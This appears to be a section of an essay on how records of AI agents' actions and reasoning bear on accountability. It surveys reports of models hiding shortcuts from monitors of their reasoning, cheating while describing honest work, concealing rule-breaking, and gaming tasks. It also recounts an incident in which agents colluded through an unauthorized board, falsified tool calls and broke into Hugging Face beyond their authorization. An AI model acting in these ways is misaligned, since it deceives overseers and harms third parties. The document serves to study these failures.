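Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while related terms in its reasoning became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run with the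 reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. But *The Most Forbidden Technique* discusses an earlier OpenAI paper with a similar result, in which models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning. An arbitrator who reads an agent's log usually doesn't know how its developer trained the model. Even before the penalty took effect, the model didn't mention about one in nine of its shortcuts, so a log that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the agent didn't take one.

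Reasoning can also be actively misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that cheated on programming tasks while their reasoning described an honest solution. This happened when researchers used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior and isn't aimed at mentions of cheating. In November 2026, peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. The descriptions were so convincing that peralice first suspected an error in the grading software.

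Apparent confessions in a log also need careful interpretation. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Google model that acknowledged a rule and a way to comply in its reasoning, then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. A commenter replied that the instructions were unclear and that some of the supposed violations were probably correct behavior, and the log supports both readings.

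Experiments are better evidence of motive than reading the records alone. *Why do models task game?* varied what a model believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. These beliefs affected how often DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks. An auditor could similarly remove the bulk discount from the supplier's quote and see whether the ordering agent still chose 500 units.

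### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from detailed records of a real incident. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

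The records were good evidence of who took part. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. To check for missing participants, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

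Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times. Agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

They could also trace some delegation. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received assignments from one coordinating agent, either directly or through others. No person had given that agent authority over the rest. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted the assignments, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

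The transcripts contain fairly direct evidence that agents recognized the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Motive is less certain. METR had an AI tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or gain access to the test's scoring system | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
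| Follow an assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often took the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's misleading description of a code change was deceptive. They also couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't test its motives by changing the conditions.

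The investigation provides even less information about human responsibility. OpenAI limited it to seven questions, mostly about events from July 7 to 13, and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Establishing what OpenAI's managers knew or could have prevented would require other records.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

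In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued that an official who contributed to a bad outcome, without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion, is still personally responsible even if others share the blame.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996 and added three obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability. All three could arise in the disputed purchase. The model's provider might point to its terms of use, and the purchasing service might call the extra zero a glitch. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers,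 deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

Signed records help with the problem of many hands by showing who contributed what, but they don't override a disclaimer. Nissenbaum favored strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm its product causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Evidence of what the producer knew would then be less important, though the parties would still need to establish what caused the harm.

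Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a more basic "responsibility gap". If neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what a machine will do, it seems unfair to hold either responsible. For example, if the model turned 50 into 500 for no reason that anyone can find, nobody could have predicted that particular mistake.

But the service didn't need to predict it. People in the business know that language models sometimes get numbers wrong, and a simple spending limit would have stopped the order. Deborah Johnson (2015) argues more generally that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility for new technology. Matthias's argument is stronger when everybody took reasonable precautions. The law can still decide who pays then, for example through strict liability or insurance, but perhaps nobody deserves blame.

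### Blaming the best-recorded person

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns of the opposite problem, in which blame falls on someone who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators received much of the early blame.

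Detailed logs could make this worse. They record the name, time and signature of the employee who clicked "approve", but may not record the manager who gave that employee 200 orders a day to approve or the designer who put the quantity in small print. A record can also carry the wrong name, as some Horizon entries did. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI agents edited a wiki under a name that differed from its administrator's only by one near-identical Cyrillic letter.

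Human approvers are sometimes at fault, and a good log can provide evidence for or against them. To judge an approver fairly, an arbitrator needs to know what the screen showed, how many other requests were waiting and whether the approver could refuse without being penalized. Recording all this means monitoring approvers even more closely, so the firm should record their workload and the screen design without tracking everything they do.

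Companies could also benefit from keeping poor records if arbitrators blame whoever is easiest to trace. The contract should therefore require records of each company's own settings and staff interventions. If the purchasing service fails to produce one of these records, the arbitrator could assume that the missing record would have hurt the service's case.
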